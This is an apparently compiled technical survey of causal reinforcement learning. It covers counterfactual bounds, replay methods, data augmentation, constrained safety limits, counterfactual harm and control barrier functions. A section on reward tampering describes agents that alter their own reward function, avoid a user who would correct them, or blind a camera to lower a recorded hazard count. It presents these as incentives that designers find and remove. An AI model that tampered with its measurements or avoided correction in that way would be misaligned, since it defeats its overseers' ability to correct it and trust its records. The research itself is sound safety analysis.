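The probabilities still limit the possible answers. In the earlier braking log, cars on wet roads crashed 20% of the time with hard braking and 50% of the time with soft braking. Suppose these rates are causal. The table divides 100 wet stops in three ways, each of which reproduces both rates.

| What would happen | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with either kind of braking | 20 | 10 | 0 |
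| Crash only with soft braking | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Crash only with hard braking | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| No crash with either | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Suppose a car braked hard on a wet road and avoided a crash. The probability that it would have crashed had it braked softly depends on the model. Of the 80 stops that avoid a crash under hard braking, 30 would end in a crash under soft braking in model A, 40 in model B and 50 in model C, giving probabilities of 37.5%, 50% and 62.5%. Models A and C are the extremes, so without further assumptions the probability lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. A definition of harm that compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened is subject to the same uncertainty.

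More data would make the end points of the range more precise but would not close the gap between them. A predictor that gives a single number hides this range. *WorldKernel* reports tests on hundreds of SCMs in which a strong predictor gave single numbers for counterfactuals that the data could not identify. On 28% of the SCMs, no valid model could produce the predictor's answer.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

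If an engineer can rerun a simulator with the same random numbers and a different action, the rerun gives the counterfactual outcome directly. Otherwise, a single answer requires an assumption about how the same noise acts under both actions. One such assumption is additivity. Another, for outcomes measured by a single number, is rank preservation, which means that a case keeps its position in the distribution when the action changes. In the slippery-road example, a car at the 95th percentile of stopping distance under soft braking would also be at the 95th percentile under hard braking. This gives the correct answer of 50 metres, whereas the additive rule gave 75.

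For crashes, the corresponding assumption is that hard braking never causes a crash that soft braking would have avoided. Only model A satisfies this assumption. An engineer might dispute it, since hard braking can lock the wheels or surprise the driver behind, and we cannot tell from the crash rates who is right.

Outcomes with several categories need a different rule. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, generate the outcome as

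Y = the category i with the largest value of log pᵢ(s, a) + gᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of category i, and each gᵢ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Y then falls in category i with probability exactly pᵢ. To answer a counterfactual question, the method draws values of g consistent with the recorded outcome, then uses them to recalculate Y with the probabilities for the other action.

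The resulting model has counterfactual stability, meaning that changing the action can change the outcome from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. With two categories, this gives model A. With more categories, several models can satisfy the condition but give different counterfactual outcomes, so the Gumbel distribution is a convenient assumption rather than an empirical finding. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) trains alternatives that match the same probabilities.

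Oberst and Sontag used their model to check a treatment policy in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The simulated patients have vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The learner had no access to the patients' glucose levels or diabetes status. The learned policy scored higher than the simulated physician's policy on standard estimates from the log, although it was actually worse.

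The counterfactual model estimates how each recorded patient would have fared under the new policy, so clinicians can break down the estimated improvement by patient and review the records of those who died but would have survived according to the model. If a prediction looks implausible, the record may show what the model left out. The counterfactuals don't all have to be correct for this purpose, because they are only used to select cases for review, but concluding that a particular patient would have lived requires much stronger support.

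### Replaying recorded episodes under a new policy

To train a policy, we usually need average outcomes rather than the outcome of each individual case, and the averages don't depend on the choice of model. In the braking table, replaying all 100 stops with soft braking gives 50 crashes in every column. Buesing and colleagues prove that, in general, if the model is correct, counterfactual outcomes averaged over the recorded cases have the same distribution as outcomes under the intervention.

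Fresh simulation from a perfect model would give the same averages, so the advantage of replay comes from imperfect models. Buesing and colleagues consider environments whose rules are easy to learn but whose circumstances are hard to generate realistically. Their algorithm, Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search (CF-GPS), takes the circumstances from experience:

1. Run a behaviour policy in the real environment and record the episode.
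2. Infer the hidden circumstances from the whole episode.
3. Simulate several new episodes in those circumstances, with actions from a planner.
4. Update the policy to imitate the simulated actions, giving much more weight to episodes with high returns.

They tested the algorithm on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. At each step, every tile had a 90% chance of appearing empty whatever it contained, so the player had to combine many observations to work out the level. The starting level was the only hidden circumstance, and the algorithm was given the true rules of the game.

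A network trained to generate levels often produced unsolvable ones, so a policy's score on generated levels was a poor estimate of its real score. Inferring levels from recorded play reduced the error, and the estimates became accurate when the network could use all 50 steps of an episode. Reweighting the recorded returns, the standard alternative, had a relative error above 0.8 because the recorded play was random. In training, CF-GPS outperformed two variants, one that used freshly generated levels and one that inferred the level from the first observation alone.

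The competing methods shared the rules and the learning procedure, so the better levels explain the gain. But the gain may not have required inference about hidden noise. The networks trained on the true levels, which a real learner would not have, so a comparison with simply replaying those stored levels would have been useful. Buesing and colleagues also assume no additional hidden confounders. They warn that poor inference could blame the agent's action for a bad result that the circumstances caused, which would make the alternatives look too good.

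### Separating luck from the effect of an action

Counterfactual outcomes can also make policy gradients less noisy by providing a baseline for an action's return. One standard method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), simulates m episodes from the same state and compares each return with the average of the others.

Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another, and luck adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. If we simulate one episode for each action, with independent luck, the difference between their returns is −19, 1 or 21. If both episodes share the same luck, the difference is always 1.

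Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, apply this idea in an algorithm called REINFORCE Look Back (RLB). One of the m episodes is real, and a model generates the others as counterfactual versions of it, with the same environmental noise but newly drawn actions. At each branching state s, the gradient estimate is

(1/m) Σⱼ (Gⱼ − bⱼ) ∇ log π(aⱼ | s)

Gⱼ is the return of episode j from that state onwards, aⱼ is its first action, and bⱼ is the average return of the other m − 1 episodes. RLB adds these estimates over the steps of the real episode, with the usual discounting.

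Kim and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions:

- the noise terms are independent of one another, both between steps and between the environment and the policy;
- their distributions don't change when the policy changes;
- the counterfactual distributions are exact for some SCM that matches the environment's transition probabilities;
- each counterfactual episode uses fresh randomness to choose its actions.

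The proof works because the noise is independent of the action under evaluation, so comparing an action with other episodes that share its noise doesn't favour any action on average. An unrecorded condition that lasts for several steps, such as a wet road the car can't detect, would violate this independence.

The SCM need not be the true one. In the route example, the storm and roadworks models both give unbiased estimates, even though they disagree about every individual trip. The choice of SCM does affect how noisy the estimates are. If a delay lowers the return by 1, the returns of the two routes always agree in the storm model and always differ by 1 in the roadworks model. With independent simulations, they differ half the time. A badly chosen SCM can therefore make learning noisier than ordinary simulation. Kim and colleagues prove that RLB has the lower variance if the standard deviation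 due to luck is at least 1 + √(m + 4) times the variation in the actions' effects. With m = 4, this factor is about 3.8.

The main experiment used Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur must jump over cacti and avoid birds. The obstacles appear at random, whatever the player does. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, on ordinary recordings. To obtain a counterfactual, they ran the model backwards from a recorded frame to the noise that would have produced it, then forwards from that noise with a different action. Obstacles in the counterfactual frames stayed much closer to the recorded ones than obstacles in ordinary predictions did. The table gives averages over 15 training runs.

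| Method | Source of the extra episodes | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Game | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| RLB | Game | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| RLOO | Learned model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| RLB | Learned model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The averages overstate the difference between typical runs. If the ranges are standard deviations, the first row is consistent with 14 runs that had about 3.6 collisions per 100 obstacles and one failed run that had about 59. RLB may therefore help mostly by avoiding an occasional failed run. That is still useful, and it makes training more reliable in the sense that results vary less between runs.

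In simpler decision problems, RLB learned faster than RLOO as luck became more important. In one of these problems, many agents shared a reward, so each agent's luck was what the others did. Computing exact counterfactuals there required extra simulations for each agent. For the same number of real interactions, RLB with exact counterfactuals did worse than a competing method that learns a baseline in hindsight. RLB did better than that method when it used a learned counterfactual model, but the model learned from pairs of outcomes with the same noise, which are rarely available outside a simulator.

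### Recombining independent parts of recorded steps

A learner can also create new cases without inferring any noise if parts of the recorded scene don't affect one another. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) introduced this approach, called CoDA. Suppose a log contains two steps in which a robot arm is too far from a block to touch it, with positions along a tabletop given in centimetres.

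| Step | Arm, before → after | Block, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded step | 10 → 12 | 50 → 50 |
| Second recorded step | 30 → 29 | 80 → 78 |
| New step | 10 → 12 | 80 → 78 |

The new step combines the arm's movement, and the action that caused it, with the movement of the other block. Each part keeps its recorded result, including the effect of its own noise, so CoDA doesn't need a model to predict the next state. It could create up to a million combinations from 1,000 such steps.

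CoDA checks that the parts are independent in both recorded steps, then repeats the check for the new combination. If the arm came from a third step in which it was at 79 centimetres, it would touch the block at 80, and CoDA would reject the combination. The noise affecting each part must also be independent. If a tilting table moves both the arm and the block, swapping them produces steps in which the table would have to tilt two ways at once.

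Pitis and colleagues report better performance in offline learning and on tasks where a robot must reach varying goals. The results depend on detecting which parts interact. A neural network's attention weights can be used for this, but they did no better than chance in the pick-and-place comparison by Seitzer and colleagues. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Seitzer's measure of influence to identify the objects that the robot can't affect at that moment, and swaps only those. It reports that offline learning becomes more robust to distribution shift.

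MoCoDA, by Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), recombines the states and actions but uses a learned model to predict what follows. This allows the parts to overlap, for example when the same arm can affect two blocks, and lets the developer choose which combinations to generate more often. In one test, it helped an offline learner solve a robot manipulation task outside the range of its data. As with RSC-SAC, errors in the model enter the training data.

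CoDA can't teach a learner about interactions missing from the log. Combining a thousand drives with a thousand pedestrians on distant pavements produces many new scenes but no information about a collision. The share of close encounters in the training data may even fall, because CoDA can't separate a car from a pedestrian who is affecting it.

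## Setting and enforcing safety limits

A causal model predicts a policy's results but doesn't specify which results are unacceptable. In the earlier braking log, always braking hard leads to a crash in 6.7% of stops, and always braking softly in 18.5%. Suppose the designer treats a crash as five times as bad as the jolt from hard braking. The expected harm per stop, measured in jolts, is then 1 + 5 × 0.067 = 1.34 for hard braking and 5 × 0.185 = 0.93 for soft braking. A learner that minimizes this harm would brake softly and crash in almost one stop in five, even with a perfect causal model.

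Any weight above about 8.5 would make hard braking the better choice. But few people could say how many jolts are as bad as a crash, and a maximum crash rate specifies the requirement directly.

### A limit in causal terms

A constrained Markov decision process adds two things to an ordinary one: a cost function c(s, a), which measures a named harm, and a limit κ. The learner's task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

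where J_r is the policy's expected total reward and J_c its expected total cost. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, J_c is the probability of a crash. The limit concerns the harm that the policy would cause once installed, so the expectation must be interventional:

J_c(π) = E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) | do(aₜ = π(sₜ)) ]

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* writes the expected reward of a policy in the same way.

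This limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still do more harm in some conditions than in others. Always braking hard meets a limit of 10%, even though the car crashes in 20% of stops on wet roads. *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter goal: the policy must respect the limit in every context, such as each type of road and density of traffic.

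### Training with a price on harm

Lagrangian training replaces the limit with a price λ for each unit of harm and adjusts the price until the policy complies. The objective is

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ)

and the training goes as follows:

1. Start with λ at zero.
2. Improve the policy, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Estimate the new policy's expected cost, J_c.
4. Change λ to λ + η(J_c − κ), or to zero if the result is negative. The constant η sets the size of the adjustment.
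5. Repeat from step 2 until the average reward and cost settle, then check the final policy against the limit.

Suppose a car can't detect water, its only reward is −1 for each jolt, the crash-rate limit κ is 0.10 and the step size η is 10. At first the car always brakes softly. Its crash rate exceeds the limit by 0.085, so the crash penalty λ rises by 0.85 per round. After ten rounds λ is 8.5, which is high enough for the reduction in crashes to outweigh the jolts from hard braking, so the policy switches to hard braking. Its crash rate is now 0.033 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.33 and the policy switches back to soft braking.

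Averaged over many training rounds, the car brakes hard 72% of the time and crashes in 10% of stops, which is the limit. But each policy has a crash rate of either 6.7% or 18.5%, so a developer who stops training at an arbitrary round may install one that breaks the limit. A policy that chooses hard braking at random 72% of the time would meet it exactly. The early policies also break the limit, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator or on logged data.

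### When the log omits a cause of harm

If the log doesn't record the road surface, the same procedure can fail undetected. The logged crash rate for soft braking is 7.0%, which is below the limit, so the penalty on crashes stays at zero and training produces a car that always brakes softly. The car appears to meet the limit, but its true crash rate is 18.5%.

The bounds from the earlier section avoid this mistake but can't certify a safe policy either. They put the crash rate under hard braking between 0.055 and 0.715. Certifying that a policy meets a 0.10 ceiling requires an upper bound of at most 0.10, so hard braking fails even though its true rate is 0.067. Soft braking also fails, with an upper bound of 0.387.

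Assuming weaker confounding narrows the bounds, but a wrong assumption can lead the analyst to certify the wrong action. The upper bound for soft braking falls to 9.6% if the analyst assumes that the hidden variable changes the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1.4, but the true factor is 9. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calculates bounds for policies that run indefinitely, and these bounds also depend on how much confounding the analyst allows for.

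Recording the missing variable, the road surface, addresses the cause of the problem and lets back-door adjustment give the correct 6.7%. If the car can also detect water while driving, it can brake hard only on wet roads. It then crashes in 9.5% of stops and brakes hard in only 30% of them, instead of 72%.

A new sensor can even make an old log useful. *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* (2020) shows that when a learner observes the missing variables online, the incomplete log supplies linear constraints on the unknown effects. In the braking example, the logged crash rate for hard stops gives

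0.161 = 0.794 × wet-road rate + 0.206 × dry-road rate

Cars with the new sensor can measure the two shares if their drivers are like those in the log. If tests on dry roads then give a crash rate of 1%, the equation gives a rate of 20% for wet roads without any tests on wet roads.

**Limited trials** remove confounding by assigning the braking at random, for example on a test track with foam obstacles. They work even if nobody has thought of the hidden variable. However, like the adjusted figures, the result applies only to the trial's mix of wet and dry roads. A low ceiling also requires many trials. Agreement between a small trial and the log is weak evidence that the rest of the log is sound, since *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves limits on how well experiments can measure hidden confounding.

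**Falling back to a known safe action** requires the least knowledge. Neither kind of braking qualifies as safe here, but driving more slowly might. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that may have only half its usual grip can keep the same stopping distance by driving at 71% of its usual speed. The developer needs a worst-case figure for grip but not the probability of rain. The drawback is that passengers arrive later. The car must slow down early, because no safe action remains once it is too close to an obstacle. A sensible plan is to start with the fallback and relax it as sensors and trials provide better evidence.

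### Learning to drive within a limit

Lin and colleagues' FUSION learns safe driving from a fixed set of driving records. It trains a transformer, a neural network that predicts each item in a sequence from earlier ones, in two ways. The first, which they call a causal world model, trains the network to predict the next action, each part of the next state, and the remaining reward and cost. The second, bisimulation learning, trains it to give similar internal codes to situations that lead to similar rewards, costs and next states. For example, two junctions should get the same code if they differ only in scenery, but not if they differ in collision risk.

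When the car drives, the network receives a target reward and a cost limit, and generates actions to match. After each step, the algorithm subtracts the cost incurred from the limit. If the network predicts a future cost lower than the result, the algorithm uses that prediction as the new limit.

The training data were 2,000 drives by rule-based drivers in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Colliding or leaving the road added a cost of 1 and ended the drive, and speeding added a smaller cost at each step. The cost limit was 1 per drive. The table gives average costs and success rates in the original traffic and in traffic 1.5 times as dense as in training. BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ are standard methods for learning offline under a cost limit.

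| Method | Cost, original traffic | Success | Cost, denser traffic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION without the world model | 0.67 | 41% | 0.60 | 24% |
| FUSION without bisimulation | 3.46 | 58% | 5.60 | 8% |

In dense traffic, FUSION was the only method tested that stayed within the safety cost limit and usually reached its destination. CPQ kept its cost low by barely moving from its starting point.

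However, an average cost below 1 is a poor measure of collisions. A drive ends at the first collision or departure from the road, and 82% of FUSION's drives in dense traffic succeeded, so these events can account for only about 0.18 of the average cost of 0.90. Most of the cost must have come from speeding. A developer who wants to limit collisions should set a separate limit for them.

It's also doubtful how much of the safety gain comes from causal modeling. Without the world model, FUSION completed far fewer drives but still met the limit. Without bisimulation, it far exceeded the limit. Bisimulation therefore seems to explain most of the safety gain, and it compares predicted consequences without needing a causal graph. The world model does have a causal graph, but its arrows come from the network's attention weights, which were an unreliable guide in tests by Seitzer and colleagues.

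The FUSION tests didn't isolate hidden confounding. A later paper, *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025), addresses it directly, aiming to keep the probability of staying safe for a whole episode at or above 1 − ε. To estimate this probability, Jing and Nakahira define a modified decision process that freezes as soon as the state becomes unsafe and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the state is still safe. The expected return then equals the probability of staying safe, so causal methods for estimating returns from confounded logs can also estimate safety. The controller may take only actions that keep the estimate high enough, and Jing and Nakahira prove that such an action always exists under their assumptions.

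This approach looks far enough ahead to avoid situations with no safe way out, such as driving fast past a bus that may hide a child. But it assumes that the hidden variable depends only on the current visible state. A road that stays wet would violate this assumption. The approach also needs something like a proxy or an instrument to estimate the returns, and the evidence for it comes from simulations.

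### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

The limits so far count bad outcomes whether or not they would have happened without the action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that people also care whether the action made someone worse off. In its example, half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is also 80%.

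A learner that counts survivors has no reason to prefer either. But treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have lived untreated, while treatment 2 does so in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken)

where both utilities refer to the same case, and the default here is no treatment. Benefit is the same difference in the other direction. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both raise survival by 0.3. Subtracting λ times the harm from the utility breaks the tie. At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

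Adding a fixed penalty for deaths under treatment 2 works only until the effects of the treatments change. If a new formulation made treatment 2 harmless and a contaminated batch made treatment 1 lethal to some patients, the penalty would favour the wrong treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some such change, even if the learner trains again. The theorem requires at least two alternatives to the default and a utility that depends on outcomes. It does not show that such a change is likely.

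They also applied the measure to a published dose-response model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. This large weight changed the dose only slightly, which suggests that the expected harm was small to begin with.

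The main objection is that the calculation requires a known SCM. The theory also assumes no hidden confounders. Experiments can only narrow the harm to a range, as with the braking counterfactuals. Survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it are compatible with a harm from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment. The value of 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that the patients it kills are no more or less likely than others to have recovered on their own. A regulator can therefore check a limit on deaths by experiment, but not, in general, a limit on counterfactual harm. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm when the SCM is unknown.

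Whether withholding treatment counts as harm also depends on the default. It causes no harm by definition if the default is no treatment, but if the default is treatment 1, it harms the 30% of patients whom treatment 1 would have saved.

Comparison with a default can also give strange results when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. If a car hits a pedestrian whom the next car would have hit anyway, the simple definition assigns no harm to the first car. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a more complex measure that follows particular causal paths. Under a rival definition, an action is harmful if the outcome falls below a default level of utility and another available action would have done better. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition classifies harmless actions as harmful in some examples and is too hard to compute for models with many or continuous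 variables.

### Incentives to tamper with the measurement

All these methods assume that the recorded reward or cost reflects what actually happened. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to find ways an agent could gain by changing the record. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with squares for the agent's decisions and diamonds for its rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it chooses.

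To check whether the agent has an incentive to influence a variable, the designer follows the arrows forward from the agent's decisions. If no path leads through that variable to a reward, the agent can't gain by influencing it and has no incentive to do so. If there is a path, the agent may have one, but the diagram can't prove it.

In a simple grid world, the agent should push diamonds but not rocks into a goal area. Its initial reward function wrongly pays for rocks. Visiting a user corrects the function, while stepping on two special squares changes the sign of the payment for rocks or diamonds. The diagram contains the path

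action → later reward function → reward

and the agent's best policy is to make both payments positive and collect everything.

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function, which removes this path. But if the agent takes into account how its own later choices will change, a longer path remains:

action → later reward function → later action → state → reward

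Such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later choices has no such incentive, so it neither avoids the user nor steps on the special squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues state the assumptions behind this result, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

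Another remedy is to treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. The agent then has a reason to seek more information but no reason to falsify it. However, the agent might still get the information by unacceptable means, such as forceful interrogation.

Designers can apply the same check to a safety limit. If a car's camera is used to count near misses, a causal path runs from the steering through the camera's view to the recorded count. A policy could lower the count by driving where glare blinds the camera. Recording near misses with equipment that the car can't influence would remove that path.

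### Control barrier functions

Control engineers usually enforce limits at every moment instead of on average. A control barrier function h is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. The controller must ensure that

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 1 metre per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.25 metres per second. The robot slows as it gets closer and never reaches the obstacle. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

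In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the filter during training and penalise the policy whenever the filter corrects it. They want the trained policy to work safely without the filter. They tested this on a simulated navigation task in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter in use | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
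| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone relied on it heavily. Most of the improvement without a filter came from the penalty, although training with both did better than the penalty alone when random disturbances affected the robot's movement (91.7% against 87.6%). Removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, a serious increase if each failure could injure someone.

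Yang and colleagues then took policies trained in simulation and ran them without a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot steered around obstacles even when the commands it was given would have led to a collision. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled under a policy trained without the method. They don't report the number of trials or the failure rate, so these results show that the method can work on hardware, but not that the robot meets a particular limit.

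The mathematical guarantee applies to a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity with the filter active, and it allows a small error that disappears as the time steps shrink. It doesn't cover the humanoid, which has momentum, can slip, and ran its policy without the filter.

More generally, the guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts the effects of actions. Suppose the earlier car, which needs 30 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one, is 40 metres from an obstacle. If the road is wet, a filter that assumes it is dry will calculate a margin of 10 metres when the car is actually 10 metres too close to stop in time.

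Some methods learn this model from data. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (2024) builds barriers from recorded trajectories, and one of its methods fits its model only to safe ones. Any hidden confounding in those recordings can carry over into the barrier. *LBA-CBF* (2026) addresses cases where an unobserved property of the robot's dynamics changes during use. Its filter uses recent movements to evaluate the barrier condition under several candidate models. For the car, the candidates might be a dry-road model and a wet-road model, though gentle driving may give little evidence about which is correct.

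Causal discovery could help choose the variables for these models. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) sets actions at random and tests which observed variables respond. In a simulated walking task, the researchers added 12 variables that the robot couldn't affect but that shared a hidden cause with its recorded actions. A method based on mutual information wrongly classified an average of 11.8 of them as controllable, compared with 0.2 for the randomised test.

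A barrier built on one of those false variables could lead the filter to choose an action that doesn't prevent the harm. But a barrier also needs variables that the robot can't control, such as the road surface or a pedestrian's movement, and the test would not select these. Random actions are also risky on real hardware, so the engineer would need a simple, conservative filter before running the test.

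## Testing a claimed gain in simulation, on hardware and in service

A method that uses a causal graph usually differs from its baseline in other ways too. It may have a different network, extra inputs or more training, and any of these can raise its score. To find out whether the graph helped, a developer has to change one thing at a time, first in the test conditions and then in the method.

### Changing one variable at a time

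Suppose driving software has trained only in conditions where the wipers are on whenever the road is wet. The tester first measures its crash rate in similar conditions. They then set one variable to a new value, let its effects follow, change nothing else directly, and measure again. The variables tested should include some that are irrelevant according to the causal graph. In these invented results, each figure is the crash rate in 2,000 simulated stops.

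| Change | Policy with a graph | Policy without a graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Wipers switched off on wet roads | 2% | 9% |
| Less grip on wet roads | 6% | 6% |
| Dashboard clock set six hours ahead | 2% | 2% |

The graph protects the car when the wipers and the road are no longer linked, but not when the road becomes more slippery. Reporting only the averages, 3% and 4.75%, would hide this difference.

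If both policies had crashed more often with the wipers off, the likely explanations would be that the wipers have a real effect that the graph leaves out, or that the policy still detects them through another input, such as a camera image. An easier way to test an irrelevant variable is to give the software the same situation twice, changing only that variable, and compare the actions it chooses. This can reveal a false dependence before it causes a crash.

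Testing one change at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A car may have enough braking margin for worn brake pads or a wet road, but not for both. With ten variables, a simulator can test all 45 pairs. On a test track, engineers can start with pairs of variables whose arrows in the causal graph lead to the same outcome.

### Comparisons that isolate the graph

The next step is to keep the test conditions fixed and change the method. Every version should have the same network size, training time and amount of tuning.

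| Comparison | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Same network without the graph | Whether the graph changes the result at all |
| Random graph with the same number of arrows | Whether the particular arrows matter, or only having fewer inputs |
| True graph, where known | How much performance errors in the learned graph cost |
| No graph, but more varied training data | Whether better data could replace the graph |
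| Data without confounding | Whether the gain comes from removing confounding |

Suppose a policy scores 60 without a graph, 70 with random graphs, 80 with the learned graph and 82 with the true one. About half of the learned graph's 20-point gain seems to come from having fewer inputs, and perfect causal discovery would add only two more points. The tester should try several random graphs, because any one may remove an essential input.

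For the last comparison, the hidden variable should remain but no longer influence the logged actions. In the earlier braking log, drivers braked hard in 34% of stops, mostly on wet roads. If they had chosen at random when to brake hard, the logged crash rates would have been 6.7% for hard braking and 18.5% for soft, the same as the causal rates. Back-door adjustment would then have nothing to correct. A method that still beats its baseline by a wide margin must have some other advantage, as DoSAC did when it beat SAC without added noise. This test applies only to claims about confounding, since a graph can also help by reducing the data a learner needs.

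### How many trials a safety limit needs

Suppose a robot completes 50 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.058

The robot's true failure rate could therefore be almost 6%, and it would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

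Each observed failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate. One failure in 50 trials gives an upper limit of 9.1%, and the mobile robot that failed in four of its 54 real runs could have a failure rate as high as about 16%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and run under the conditions of use. If only 15 of the 50 trials took place on wet roads, the upper limit on the failure rate for wet roads is 18%. More simulated trials give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, but they don't correct for differences between the simulator and the real world.

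Comparing two policies can take even more trials than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between crash rates of 2% and 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 trials of each policy. Those trials compare only the two finished policies, so a tester who wants to compare the training methods must also repeat the training with different random seeds.

### What CausalWorld allows

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulator designed for changing one variable at a time. A robot with three fingers pushes, lifts and stacks blocks to fill a goal shape. The robot's score is the share of the shape's volume that the blocks fill, so different tasks use the same scale.

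The tester can set variables such as gravity, friction, colour, and the size and mass of the blocks. Each variable has two separate ranges, A for training and B for testing. Block mass, for example, ranges from 15 to 45 grams in A and from 45 to 100 grams in B. To test robustness to mass alone, the tester draws the mass from B and every other variable from A. The benchmark provides 12 standard tests for each of four basic tasks, and Ahmed and colleagues ran 200 episodes per test.

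The experiment used 180 agents, one for each combination of three standard algorithms, four tasks, three training schedules and five random seeds. In the pushing task, agents trained on only one goal could handle new starting positions for the block but not new goals. Agents trained on varied goals could handle both.

When every variable changed at random in each training episode, the agents learned almost nothing about pushing. Across the four tasks, they rarely had any significant success, even after 100 million steps. Comparing a method that uses a causal graph with an agent trained on varied data is therefore fair only if that agent can learn the task. Beating an agent that never learned to push is weak evidence for the causal method.

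These results show what the benchmark can measure, but not what causal graphs contribute, because none of the agents used one. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used the same 12 tests to evaluate a causal method, and *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) used the benchmark to study transfer between tasks and the order of training.

A laboratory can build the real robot for about $5,000, but can't change the gravity acting on it. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to the real robot is possible only for tasks limited to variables the robot can physically act on. Agents also choose their own actions in these experiments, so the experiments don't test learning from a confounded log.

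### The controls applied to a survey's experiments

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* introduces environments for several problems that CausalWorld's standard tests don't cover, and reports five studies. The table gives one main result from each. In studies A to D, higher scores are better.

| Study | Causal version | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading inputs | Policy with four useful inputs | Policy with the same four and eight misleading ones | 500 against 15 |
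| B: hidden condition | Policy that infers the condition | Policy that takes no account of it | 98.7 against 74.7 |
| C: confounded log | Policy with a proxy | Policy that ignores the proxy | 0.712 against 0.432 |
| D: altered images | Policy after further training | Same policy before it | −13.1 against −43.0 |
| E: explanations | Importance scores from a learned model | Random scores | Variance of 0.013 against 0.075 |

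Study A is the pole-balancing experiment mentioned earlier. Eight inputs indicate the best action during training but become noise in the test. The researchers removed these misleading inputs by hand, so the experiment doesn't test causal discovery. A useful control would be to train the standard policy with the eight inputs scrambled in some episodes.

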